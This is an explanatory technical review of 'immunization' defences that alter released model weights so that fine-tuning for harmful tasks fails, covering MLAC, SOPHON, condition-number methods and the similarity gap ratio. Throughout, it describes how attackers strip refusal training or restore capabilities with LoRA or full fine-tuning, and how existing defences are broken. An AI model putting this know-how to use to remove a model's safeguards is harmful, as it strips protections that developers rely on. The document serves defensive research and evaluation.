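# Parameter-level and representation-level defences against fine-tuning released models for harmful uses

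## The released model, its classifier head and the two levels of defence

A pre-trained model is a neural network trained on a large general dataset so that other people can adapt it to narrower tasks. Many developers publish the weights, the numbers set by training, and anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model by continuing the training on their own data. Fine-tuning accounts for much of the value of a published model, but it works just as well for purposes the developer wanted to rule out. One response, which researchers call immunization, is to alter the weights before release so that fine-tuning for a chosen harmful task fails or takes more effort than it is worth, while permitted uses go on as before. The data or task that the developer wants to block is called the restricted domain.

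What counts as harmful depends on the kind of model. In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) worry that someone could retrain an image classifier to infer a sensitive trait, such as race from photographs of faces. For image generators, the standard case is imitating an artist's style without consent, which Zheng and Yeh (2023) try to prevent in *IMMA*. A language model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can stop refusing them after fine-tuning on examples of compliance. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) mention phishing as one use for such a model.

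Safeguards outside the weights do little to stop people from fine-tuning a released model for harmful uses. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reviewed such safeguards in *Self-Destructing Models*. A licence restrains only people who choose to follow it, deleting a few lines of code removes an image generator's safety filter, and Meta's Llama weights leaked online even though Meta had restricted access to them. After release, the developer controls neither the data nor the procedure used for further training, so any protection has to be in the weights themselves.

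### Backbone and head

It is convenient to split a classifier in two. The backbone (or encoder) $f$ turns an input $x$ into a vector of numbers, the features (or representations). The classifier head is a matrix $W$ with one row per class, and it turns the features into class scores:

$$z = W f(x)$$

The score of a class is the dot product of its row with the feature vector, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. (Most heads also add a constant to each score.)

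Nearly all of the learned weights are in the backbone $f$. ResNet-18, a small and common image classifier, has about 11 million weights in its backbone, which produces 512 features. A head that maps those features to the 196 car models of the Stanford Cars dataset adds only about 100,000 more. An attacker with a new set of classes has no use for the old head and replaces it with a new matrix $W'$ that has one row for each new class.

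Language models end in the same way. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) write the score of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as the dot product of the network's final internal vector with a stored vector for that token. The stored vectors correspond to $W$, but an attacker rarely needs to replace them, because the harmful task uses the same vocabulary. Diffusion models, the usual image generators, learn to predict the noise in a corrupted image, and Deng and colleagues point out that the typical network for this has no separate final component to reinitialise. The discarded head is therefore mainly a problem when defending classifiers.

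### What an attacker can do with the weights

Using the model as released costs nothing, and succeeds only if the model can already do the harmful task. Failing that, the attacker can throw away $W$, freeze the backbone and train a new linear head on its features. This is a linear probe. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, write it as a minimisation over the new head alone:

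$$\min_{W'} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(W' f(x),\, y\big)$$

The sum runs over the attacker's labelled examples, and $\ell$ is a loss such as cross-entropy. An attacker who also trains $f$ is doing full fine-tuning, either with a new head or, if the number of classes matches, with the old one.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes the whole network's behaviour by training fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It leaves an original weight matrix $\theta$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so the adapted weights are $\theta + AB$. If $\theta$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the inner dimension of $AB$ is 16, the attacker trains about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

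Deng and colleagues measured most of these options on an undefended image classifier. They pre-trained it on ImageNette, a set of ten easy object classes, and used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, as a stand-in for the restricted domain. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Attacker's choice | Accuracy after 5 epochs | Accuracy after 20 epochs |
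|---|---|---|
| Use the model as released | 9.3% (no training) | 9.3% (no training) |
| New head, frozen backbone (linear probe) | 28.5% | 44.5% |
| New head, full fine-tuning | 79.1% | 85.1% |
| Old head, full fine-tuning | 78.5% | 84.8% |
| Train from scratch | 59.5% | 62.7% |

Full fine-tuning is the bargain in this table. Five epochs of it beat twenty epochs of training from random weights by about 16 percentage points, because the backbone arrives with features that carry over to the new images. (The advantage takes a little while to show: after a single epoch the model trained from scratch was ahead, at 49% against 43%.)

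A linear probe takes little compute, because the attacker can run each image through the frozen backbone once, store the features, and fit a small matrix to them. But here the probe ended 18 points below training from scratch. It is more useful in the case that Zheng and colleagues describe, where the attacker has too little data to train a model from scratch. In a test of a defence, a probe that reaches 40% on the protected model shows that the defence had almost no effect, since the probe reached only 44.5% on the unprotected one.

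The evidence for LoRA comes from image generators and language models. Zheng and Yeh applied LoRA to versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, from which an earlier method had erased particular artists' styles. Training on 20 images restored the styles within a few epochs. Lu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on sets of at most 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Without a defence, a moderation model judged an average of 71% of the model's answers to harmful test questions to be harmful.

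Henderson and colleagues distinguish between the data and the compute that an attacker saves by starting from a released model. They state the defender's aim as removing these savings until the attacker "would rather start from scratch". Training from scratch is realistic for a small image classifier but mostly not for a large language model, and Rosati and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot afford it. Under that assumption, preventing harmful fine-tuning of the released weights would stop the attacker altogether, at least until someone else publishes a comparable unprotected model.

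### What the defence's objective measures

Defences of this kind all change the weights, but they differ in their objective, the quantity that the defender's training increases or decreases.

A parameter-level defence trains the model on an objective computed from its outputs. Usually the defender simulates an attack during training by fine-tuning a copy of the model for some steps, measures the copy's loss on restricted data, and adjusts the original weights to increase that loss. SOPHON works this way. The objective does not require the model's features to change, though they may change a great deal.

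The objective of a representation-level defence scores $f(x)$ itself, for instance by how much information the features contain about the harmful label or how they are spread out in space. The method of Zheng and colleagues belongs to this group, although it is motivated by training speed. It aims to make a linear probe on the harmful task converge slowly by raising the condition number of the probe's loss, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. With a squared-error loss, the curvature is given, up to a constant factor, by the matrix $F^\top F$, where each row of $F$ holds the features of one harmful example. This matrix doesn't involve the attacker's head or the harmful labels, so the condition number depends only on the features.

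The distinction matters because a model's outputs can be bad while its features stay good. Suppose one feature is active only on restricted images. A large weight in $W$ from that feature to a single class will send every restricted image to that class, and accuracy on the restricted domain will collapse. The backbone has not changed, so an attacker can recover the accuracy by fitting a new head. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) warned in *Non-Transferable Learning* that a penalty on outputs might affect only the classifier and leave the feature extractor much as it was, so that a small number of labelled examples would undo the penalty's effect.

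Representation-level defences also have a gap, because their condition holds for the backbone as released and full fine-tuning changes the backbone. Henderson and colleagues compared their own method with adversarial censoring on a very small language model that they wanted to stop from identifying gender in biographies. Adversarial censoring, an older technique that trains the backbone to hide a trait from a classifier placed on top of it, had no visible effect on the attacker's accuracy after fine-tuning. Their own method, which simulated the fine-tuning, kept the attacker's accuracy close to that of a randomly initialised model. The comparison covers only one small model and one dataset, and later representation-level methods are stronger than adversarial censoring. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a condition on features protects better than one on parameters. Simulating the attack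 accounts for changes to the backbone, provided that the real attacker behaves something like the simulated one.

### Other uses of the same labels

Authors do not agree on these names. The closest match is in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, a survey by Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), which sorts methods into "output space" and "feature space" regularization and places SOPHON only in output space. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), is also close to the usage above. It uses "parameter-level mechanisms" for what Henderson's group proposed and presents it alongside the removal of harmful representations.

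Other 2026 papers on language models use these terms differently. For Lu and colleagues, a parameter-based defence limits how far the weights drift from the base model during fine-tuning, and a representation-based defence limits the drift of internal activations. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, draw a similar line between "weight-level" and "activation-level" methods, argue that neither constraint is enough alone, and combine the two. Both papers propose methods that act during fine-tuning, which suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the extra penalty, so good results for a "weight-level" defence in this sense are not evidence about released models.

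Papers also classify the same method differently. Booster, a defence for language models, penalises the drop in harmful loss after a simulated harmful step. It is parameter-level because its objective measures a loss, but *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) lists it under "perturbation and representation-based alignment". The condition number can also belong to either category. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) raises the condition number of the harmful loss with respect to the language model's own weights, so the condition number is no longer just a property of the features.

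Some methods combine the two levels. Non-transferable learning multiplies an output loss by a distance between the features of permitted and restricted data. RepNoise, a method for language models, combines suppression of harmful outputs with a term that pushes harmful features towards noise. Classifying these methods as parameter-level or representation-level is of little use, and one has to check whether the feature term still has any effect after the attacker replaces the head or retrains the backbone.

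### From non-transferable learning to immunization

This line of work began as a way to protect intellectual property. Wang and colleagues wanted a model's owner to decide which data it would work on, and non-transferable learning (NTL) aims to do this by training the model to perform badly on all other data. They focused on the model as released. According to the survey by Hong and colleagues, the original paper tested attacks that fine-tune on permitted data but not on restricted data. Deng and colleagues later ran that second test on CIFAR-10, and full fine-tuning brought an NTL-protected model to between 84% and 87% accuracy, about the same as the unprotected model reached.

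Henderson's group first described self-destructing models in 2022, which shifted the goal of defence to how a model behaves after fine-tuning. Most parameter-level defences derive from their training method, MLAC. Zheng and Yeh applied the idea to image generators in 2023 and called this "immunizing" the model. In 2024, SOPHON applied simulated fine-tuning to image classifiers and diffusion models, and Rosati and colleagues set out the conditions that an immunized language model should meet. The condition-number work of 2025 defined an immunized model precisely, but only for linear models.

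In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues argued that a high condition number does not by itself make harmful training slow, because the theorem behind it gives only an upper bound on the remaining error, and the real error can fall much faster than the bound. Their remedy also flattens the harmful loss around the released weights, and they report better resistance in large language models. Li, Wang and colleagues are less hopeful in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, published the same month. They tested four existing defences, varying the attacker's harmful data, fine-tuning settings or initial form of the weights one at a time. In many cases the immunized model relearned the harmful task nearly as well as an unprotected model.

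## Setting the goal and the measure of success

If an immunized model relearns a harmful task "nearly as well", whether it has failed depends on what its developer was trying to prevent and whom they were trying to stop. Before building a defence, a developer has to specify the restricted domain, the permitted uses, the data an attacker will have, and how much the attacker can spend.

### What the defender has to specify

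The restricted domain can be a kind of data or a particular task on that data. To prevent the racial profiling that worries Deng and colleagues, a developer could block all face classification, which requires only face images, or block only classification by race, which also requires race labels but still allows other uses of face images.

Permitted uses include using the model as released and, for most open-weight models, fine-tuning it for harmless tasks. A defence can preserve the released model's performance and still make the model useless for harmless fine-tuning.

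The attacker will rarely have the same data as the defender. Deng and colleagues allow for this by splitting the restricted training set into halves, one for the defence and one for the attack. This test is fairly lenient because both halves come from the same source. In a harder test by Li and colleagues, the defender knew only the names of the restricted classes and had to train on synthetic images. Measured protection for a car-recognition task fell by about two-thirds.

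Budgets vary even more. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish four kinds of actor:

- ordinary users, who run what others have published
- skilled developers with one compute node and public LoRA tools
- professional teams that can do full fine-tuning
- well-resourced actors with money and computing power comparable to a model developer's

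Developers should plan for the budget of the best-funded group that would bother to strip the safeguards and publish the result, rather than for the typical user. Once a professional team has done this, everyone else can download the modified model.

### The immunization conditions and SOPHON's goals

Rosati and colleagues turned these choices into four conditions in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. Here $M_t$ is the original model after $t$ steps of fine-tuning and $M^*_t$ is the immunized model after the same number of steps, so $M^*_0$ is the immunized model as released. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness $h$, such as the score of a toxicity classifier, and a threshold $\phi$, the most harm they will accept.

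**Resistance** comes in two strengths. Strong resistance means that harmful fine-tuning never pushes the model past the threshold, however long it runs:

$$h(M^*_t) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t$$

Weak resistance requires this only up to some number of steps $T$, which the defender tries to push beyond what the attacker can afford.

**Stability** means that the immunized model is still about as good at harmless tasks. With a capability measure $c$ and a reference dataset $D_{\text{ref}}$:

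$$c(M^*_0, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx c(M_0, D_{\text{ref}})$$

The model also shouldn't become less safe in other ways, for instance easier to manipulate with prompts.

**Generalization** means that a defence also resists fine-tuning on harmful data that the defender didn't use. In-domain generalization covers new samples of the same kind of harm, such as different toxic text. Cross-domain generalization covers other kinds of harm and is much more demanding. For example, a defence built with toxic text would also have to stop an attacker who trains on answers to dangerous questions.

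**Trainability** means that fine-tuning on a harmless dataset improves the immunized model about as much as it improves the original, in about as many steps. Rosati and colleagues make this condition optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But they expect that people who want to fine-tune such a model for harmless purposes would try to remove the defence.

SOPHON has three goals, which Deng and colleagues state in terms of losses. Let $L_S$ be the loss on the original task, $L_R$ the loss on restricted data, and $\mathrm{FT}$ the attacker's fine-tuning. Intactness asks for $L_S(M^*_0) \approx L_S(M_0)$. Non-transferability asks the immunized model, as released, to do much worse on restricted data than a fine-tuned copy of the original, and non-fine-tunability asks for the same after the attacker has fine-tuned it too:

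$$L_R(\mathrm{FT}(M^*_0)) \gg L_R(\mathrm{FT}(M_0))$$

The two lists mostly overlap:

| Requirement | Rosati and colleagues | SOPHON |
|---|---|---|
| Poor at the restricted task as released | Assumed | Non-transferability |
| Poor at it after fine-tuning | Resistance | Non-fine-tunability |
| Still good at the original task | Stability | Intactness |
| Holds for data the defender did not use | Generalization | Not a separate goal |
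| Open to harmless fine-tuning | Trainability (optional) | Not a goal |

Non-transferability deserves its own check, even though non-fine-tunability includes it as the case of an attacker who takes zero steps. Deng and colleagues, for example, pre-trained a diffusion model on small pictures of everyday objects and treated faces as the restricted domain. Before any defence or fine-tuning, the model's loss on faces was 0.477, about the same as the 0.479 reached by a model trained on faces from scratch for 20 epochs. An attacker could therefore have used the released model without training it.

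SOPHON has no trainability goal, which is a serious omission for a developer whose users mainly want to fine-tune. Li and colleagues include trainability among their three requirements for an immunized model.

### Two reference points

Accuracy after an attack is hard to interpret without two baselines. The first is the accuracy that the same attack reaches on the undefended model, which shows whether the defence had any effect. The second is the accuracy of a model trained from scratch on the attacker's data, which shows whether the released weights still help the attacker.

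In the CIFAR-10 experiment from the previous section, the released weights raised the attacker's accuracy by about 22 percentage points, from 62.7% when training from scratch to 85.1% after full fine-tuning. A defence that holds the attacker to 62.7% removes that whole gain. Lowering accuracy further adds no protection, because the attacker can always discard the weights and train from scratch. SOPHON held the attacker to between 10.4% and 15.2%, far below the necessary level. Deng and colleagues count any accuracy between the from-scratch and full fine-tuning results as a partial success for the attacker.

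Almost no attacker can train a large language model from scratch, so the second reference point is missing and the defender needs a fixed threshold instead. Rosati and colleagues suggest using the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. They also describe a weaker threshold, which the defended model meets if it ends up less harmful than the undefended model after the same attack. They think meeting this threshold is a useful early research goal but don't consider it an actual defence.

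### The similarity gap ratio

The most common summary number in this literature corresponds to that weaker threshold. Zheng and Yeh introduced the similarity gap ratio (SGR) for image generators, and later work extended it to classifiers and language models. If $U(M)$ is the harmful-task performance that an attacker reaches starting from model $M$, then

$$\mathrm{SGR} = \frac{U(M_0) - U(M^*_0)}{U(M_0)} \times 100$$

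An SGR of 0 means that the defence made no difference, and a negative SGR means that the attacker did better with the immunized model.

Li and colleagues report a useful example. They applied the condition-number method to an image classifier and trained linear probes to recognise 196 makes and models of vehicle. Average accuracy was 11.72% on the undefended model and 7.78% on the defended one, so

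$$\frac{11.72 - 7.78}{11.72} \times 100 \approx 33.6$$

The published SGR is 35.58. It differs from the result above because Li and colleagues compute the ratio after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 epochs and average the five ratios, whereas the calculation above averages the accuracies first. Averaging the ratios gives more weight to early checkpoints, where accuracy is low and a small gap is a large percentage of it.

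This matters for defences that work by slowing the attacker down. After 50 epochs the two vehicle probes had reached 14.70% and 10.81%, an SGR of about 26. On a flower-recognition task the published SGR was 5.61, but by epoch 50 the defended model had reached 78.7% and the undefended one 78.1%, so an attacker who trained that long would have lost no accuracy.

The vehicle example also shows that SGR can be high even when accuracy is low both with and without the defence. An attacker using the undefended model still misclassifies almost nine vehicles in ten, so there was little harmful capability to protect against. On Food-101, a dish-recognition task, the same defence lowered accuracy from 47.67% to 45.52%, for an SGR of 4.65. The vehicle SGR is nearly eight times as high, though the drop in percentage points is less than twice as large.

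Low accuracy in the undefended model can also mean that the test attack was weak. When Li and colleagues switched the vehicle probe to a different optimizer, the defended model reached 15.56% accuracy, higher than the undefended model had reached with the original optimizer.

SGRs are not comparable across kinds of model. For image generators, Li and colleagues measure $U$ as the similarity between the attacker's generated images and reference images that Stable Diffusion produced in the artist's style. At an SGR of around 20, the samples visibly missed the style. For a classifier, an SGR of 21 meant 22.7% accuracy instead of 28.3%. A careful report would give the accuracies in both arms at every checkpoint, the accuracy of a model trained from scratch and the accuracy of random guessing, with SGR as a supplement.

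### How large an attack to test

Critics of this research object that the attacks tested cost very little compared with pre-training. RepNoise, for instance, was tested against one epoch of fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. A community that wanted to unlock a popular model might raise a million dollars, and a state could spend 1% to 10% of the model's original training cost.

Defenders of the approach concede that it does nothing against groups that can train their own model. Rosati and colleagues leave those groups to controls on computing hardware. Defenders still think it useful to make harmful fine-tuning more expensive for everyone with less money.

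So far, defences add very little to the cost of fine-tuning a model for harmful uses. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked such defences, the best held for only several hundred steps. This is still better than ordinary refusal training, which a few steps can remove, according to *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). But Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If 5,000 steps cost $50, breaking a defence that held for 100,000 steps would cost $1,000. This is a rough estimate, because each step costs more for the largest models, which also take more expertise to fine-tune.

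A shortage of training data might hold attackers back even where the price of computation does not, though Casper and colleagues are unsure how much. It is probably only a small obstacle to removing refusals, because a few dozen examples are enough to undo current tamper-resistant methods, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Tse and colleagues say that an attacker can also prompt the safety-trained model itself to write the harmful examples.

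The objection about budgets is weaker for small image classifiers. The SOPHON experiment gave the attacker 20 epochs, or 5,000 steps, the same amount of training as the model trained from scratch. Longer attacks are still worth testing, because training from scratch had nearly levelled off at 62.7%, and an attacker with no more data might accept a much longer run if it eventually recovered the 85% that the pre-trained features allow.

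### What developers do before release

No major open-weight release of 2025 or 2026 appears to have shipped with a defence of this kind. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tamper-resistant training in the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language-model families of 2025 and several image and video generators. A developer could use such training without mentioning it, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) also lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for the open models of OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

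There is less evidence for 2026, but it supports the same conclusion. In November, Tse and colleagues still described tamper resistance as a central open problem and wrote that off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail. Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, relied on staged access for its GLM-5.3 model. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access, and it published the weights last.

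Some developers instead assume that the safeguards will fail and measure what the model can do without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before releasing it that year. For biology, OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning, with web browsing, on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on hacking competitions. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, they were at most marginally ahead of other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

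Thinking Machines, a US company, ran a similar test on its Inkling models in 2026. The company accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals are not a durable safeguard once the weights are public. It used fine-tuning to produce versions that complied with harmful requests, and found that these gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models did.

Both companies compared the fine-tuned model with models that were already available. For a language model, this is a more realistic baseline than training from scratch, because an attacker who meets a strong defence can download a different model. Immunization is therefore most useful to a developer whose model is much more capable than the unprotected alternatives, and neither gpt-oss nor Inkling was.

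## Building parameter-level protection by simulating the attacker's fine-tuning

To immunize a model, a developer has to know during training how well an attacker's fine-tuning would work on the current weights. Deng and colleagues know of no formula that reliably predicts this. The usual solution is to simulate the attack in a loop nested inside the main training loop.

### Two nested loops

The inner loop stands in for the attacker. It copies the current weights $\theta$ and takes $K$ steps of fine-tuning on restricted data. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate $a$, the copy's weights $\vartheta$ change as follows:

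$$\vartheta_0 = \theta, \qquad \vartheta_{k+1} = \vartheta_k - a\,\nabla L_R(\vartheta_k)$$

The outer loop changes $\theta$ itself. It raises the restricted loss that the copy ends up with, and a second term keeps the loss on the original task low:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \mu\, L_S(\theta) - L_R(\vartheta_K)$$

The number $\mu$ sets how strongly the developer prioritises performance on permitted tasks. After each outer step, the developer normally discards the copy and makes a new one from the updated weights.

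The idea comes from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method for finding starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. MAML's outer loop lowers the loss after fine-tuning, and the defence reverses the sign for restricted data so that the outer loop raises this loss instead.

### MLAC

Henderson and colleagues built the first defence of this kind, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). It trains one backbone with two heads, one for the permitted task and one for the harmful task. Each outer step goes like this:

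1. Copy the backbone and the harmful head, and fine-tune both for $K$ steps on harmful data.
2. Measure the copy's harmful loss after every step and take the average.
3. Change the original backbone so that this average rises and the permitted loss falls.
4. Change the harmful head and the attacker's learning rate in the opposite direction, so that the next simulated attack is stronger.
5. Train the permitted head as usual.

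The fourth step matters because a simulated attack can also fail due to a bad initial head or learning rate. The backbone would then look protected against an attack that no competent attacker would run.

In a two-class task, the outer loop can make the harmful loss very high by making the copy wrong on every example, but the attacker can then get a perfect classifier by swapping the two answers. MLAC therefore fits the best small linear correction to the copy's outputs before measuring the loss, so a copy that is always wrong counts as a success for the attacker. This correction improved protection only modestly in the experiments.

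In the experiment with biographies, Henderson and colleagues used BERT-tiny, with identifying a person's gender as the harmful task and identifying their profession as the permitted one. They first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because with the original pronouns a randomly initialised model could reach over 90% accuracy on gender from ten examples. Pre-training therefore gave the attacker almost no advantage that a defence could remove.

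Training the defence took 50,000 outer steps. The test attacker then had 50 attempts to find good settings, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and which layers to freeze. It chose the best settings using the same data used to measure its final accuracy, which favours the attacker. Henderson and colleagues repeated this search six times with different samples of the attacker's data.

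MLAC's protection depended on the length of the simulated attack. With no simulated steps and no correction, MLAC is the same as adversarial censoring, which had no visible effect. With 16 simulated steps, the attacker did about as well as with a randomly initialised model, even though real attacks could run for up to 1,000 steps. Encouragingly, a short simulation can therefore protect against an attack some sixty times as long, at least for a tiny model and one task.

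The protected model also learned professions from a few examples better than ordinary BERT-tiny did. But its MLAC training had already included professions, so the comparison favours it. Henderson and colleagues left open whether the model could still learn other harmless tasks. They also assumed that the developer knows the harmful task in advance and has data for it, an assumption that most later nested-loop defences share.

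### SOPHON's algorithm

SOPHON applies the same scheme to larger image models and to a wider range of simulated attackers. Deng and colleagues first wrote the goal as a constraint, under which the original-task loss may rise only by a small amount. This is hard to solve directly, so they replaced it with a weighted sum like the one above, averaged over a set of fine-tuning procedures $\Phi$:

$$\min_\theta \;\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, L_R(\phi(\theta)) + \mu\, L_S(\theta)$$

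In practice, SOPHON alternates between the two terms. One iteration has these steps:

1. Choose a fine-tuning setup at random, with a learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$ and a batch size between 50 and 250.
2. Choose one of two starting points, either the entire released model or the released model with a randomly reinitialised final layer.
3. Fine-tune every weight of a copy for 50 steps with Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.
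4. After each of the 50 steps, measure the copy's loss on a separate batch of restricted data, and add these losses up.
5. Change $\theta$ by one step to make the total worse for the attacker.
6. Take one ordinary training step on the original task.

Adding up the losses penalises the attacker's progress at any point in the run, not just at the end. The second starting point covers an attacker who replaces the classifier head, and SOPHON did well against this attack in its own tests.

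Step 5 is expensive if done exactly. The copy's final weights depend on $\theta$ through all 50 steps, and for plain gradient descent the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_R(\vartheta_K) = \left[\prod_{k=0}^{K-1} \big(I - a H_k\big)\right] \nabla L_R(\vartheta_K)$$

where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at step $k$. Each factor describes how a small change to the weights before a step carries over to the weights after it. Software can compute the product without ever writing out these matrices, but it normally has to keep a record of the whole simulated run in memory.

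SOPHON uses a first-order approximation, which replaces the whole product with the identity matrix. It computes the gradient at the fine-tuned copy and applies it directly to the original weights. This takes much less computation, but it ignores how changing the original weights alters the course of the attacker's fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may make the algorithm less accurate.

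Even so, the defence takes far more computation than the attack. SOPHON ran 800 iterations on three A100 GPUs with one simulated attack per GPU, which comes to about 120,000 simulated steps, compared with 5,000 steps for the standard test attack. A developer can easily run this much computation for an image classifier with 54 million weights, but the amount needed grows with the size of the model.

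### Why ordinary cross-entropy fails

The obvious way to carry out step 5 is to increase the cross-entropy loss, since normal training decreases it. Deng and colleagues found that this often breaks the training, and the gradient shows why.

Let $\hat y_i$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $i$, and let class 1 be the correct one. The probabilities come from the class scores $z_i$ through the softmax function, whose derivatives are

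$$\frac{\partial \hat y_1}{\partial z_1} = \hat y_1(1-\hat y_1), \qquad \frac{\partial \hat y_1}{\partial z_i} = -\hat y_1 \hat y_i \quad (i \neq 1)$$

Cross-entropy is $-\log \hat y_1$, so its derivative with respect to $\hat y_1$ is $-1/\hat y_1$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_1} = \hat y_1 - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_i} = \hat y_i \quad (i \neq 1)$$

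This loss works well in normal training because its gradient shrinks as the model improves. During suppression, the gradient grows as the copy gets worse. When the copy gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the gradient on that class's score has size 0.1, and when suppression has lowered the probability to 0.01, the size is 0.99. The gradient is therefore largest when the copy already performs badly, and the loss has no maximum at which suppression would stop. In the failed runs that Deng and colleagues show, the loss jumped abruptly or became an invalid number.

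They propose two replacements for classifiers, both of which the outer loop minimises. **Inverse cross-entropy** (ICE) is $-\log(1-\hat y_1)$, with gradient

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{ICE}}}{\partial z_1} = \hat y_1, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{ICE}}}{\partial z_i} = -\frac{\hat y_i\,\hat y_1}{1-\hat y_1} \quad (i \neq 1)$$

Both parts go to zero as the probability of the correct class goes to zero.

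The **uniform-distribution loss** (KLU) pushes the model towards giving all $C$ classes the same probability:

$$L_{\text{KLU}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{C} \frac{1}{C}\log\big(C\,\hat y_j\big), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{KLU}}}{\partial z_i} = \hat y_i - \frac{1}{C}$$

KLU's gradient is zero when each of the $C$ classes has probability $1/C$. KLU doesn't use the labels, so it suppresses every classification task on the restricted images, whereas ICE suppresses only the task defined by the labels.

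Diffusion models have the same problem. Their usual loss is the squared difference between the true noise $\epsilon$ and the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$, whose gradient, $2(\hat\epsilon_i - \epsilon_i)$, grows with the error. SOPHON instead minimises a **denial-of-service loss**, the squared size of the prediction itself:

$$L_{\text{DoS}} = \|\hat\epsilon\|^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{DoS}}}{\partial \hat\epsilon_i} = 2\hat\epsilon_i$$

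This teaches the model to predict no noise at all on restricted images, and the gradient disappears as it gets there.

The size of the gradient is probably not the whole explanation. SOPHON's outer loop uses Adam, which rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients, so large gradients don't translate directly into large steps. The replacement losses, ICE and KLU, also have a minimum of zero, so there is a point at which training can stop. Deng and colleagues used them more than 200 times without seeing any instability.

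ICE has a drawback related to the one MLAC's correction addresses. A model can reliably avoid the correct class only if it still recognises that class. KLU doesn't reward this recognition, because outputs that give every class the same probability contain no information about which one is correct.

### What SOPHON achieved

Deng and colleagues protected a classifier pre-trained on ImageNette against fine-tuning on five restricted domains, three with objects and two with digits. The attacker fine-tuned for 20 epochs. The unprotected classifier had 99.6% accuracy on its original task.

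| Restricted domain | Trained from scratch | Unprotected, fine-tuned | SOPHON, fine-tuned | SOPHON on original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7 | 84.9 | 14.3 | 96.2 |
| CINIC-10 | 51.3 | 74.4 | 8.8 | 97.6 |
| STL-10 | 46.3 | 71.7 | 11.0 | 97.4 |
| MNIST (digits) | 98.4 | 99.0 | 11.8 | 97.6 |
| SVHN (digits) | 84.8 | 93.2 | 19.6 | 97.8 |

The protected model was probably giving the same answer for every SVHN image, since its 19.6% accuracy matches the share of test images that show the digit 1. SVHN is therefore probably not the weakest result, even though it looks like it.

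Accuracy on the original task fell from 99.6% to 96.2%, which means 19 mistakes on the 500 test images instead of 2. Across five architectures, accuracy on the original task fell by 3.4 to 4.2 points, and the attacker's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 12% to 18%. ResNet-18, one of the five, is a poor test of the defence because fine-tuning the unprotected version (71.5%) was no better than training from scratch (72.1%).

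The choice of optimizer turned out to matter much more than the choice of restricted domain or architecture. The standard test attack uses Momentum, a fairly simple optimizer. Deng and colleagues also tried four others on CIFAR-10, and continued three of the runs for another 30 epochs because accuracy was still rising:

| Attacker's optimizer | From scratch, 20 epochs | Unprotected, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs |
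|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2 | 85.0 | 10.6 | not tested |
| Nesterov | 62.6 | 84.9 | 10.4 | not tested |
| Adagrad | 64.2 | 84.6 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Adadelta | 64.4 | 87.3 | 56.4 | 78.8 |
| Adam | 63.5 | 89.9 | 50.2 | 75.6 |

With Adam or Adadelta, an attacker who trained for long enough ended 12 to 14 points above training from scratch. Deng and colleagues call this slightly better than training from scratch and point out that it took about ten times as many epochs. The extra training is a real burden, but a small one for a model of this size. With Adam, the attacker recovered 46% of pre-training's advantage over training from scratch, and with Adadelta, 63%.

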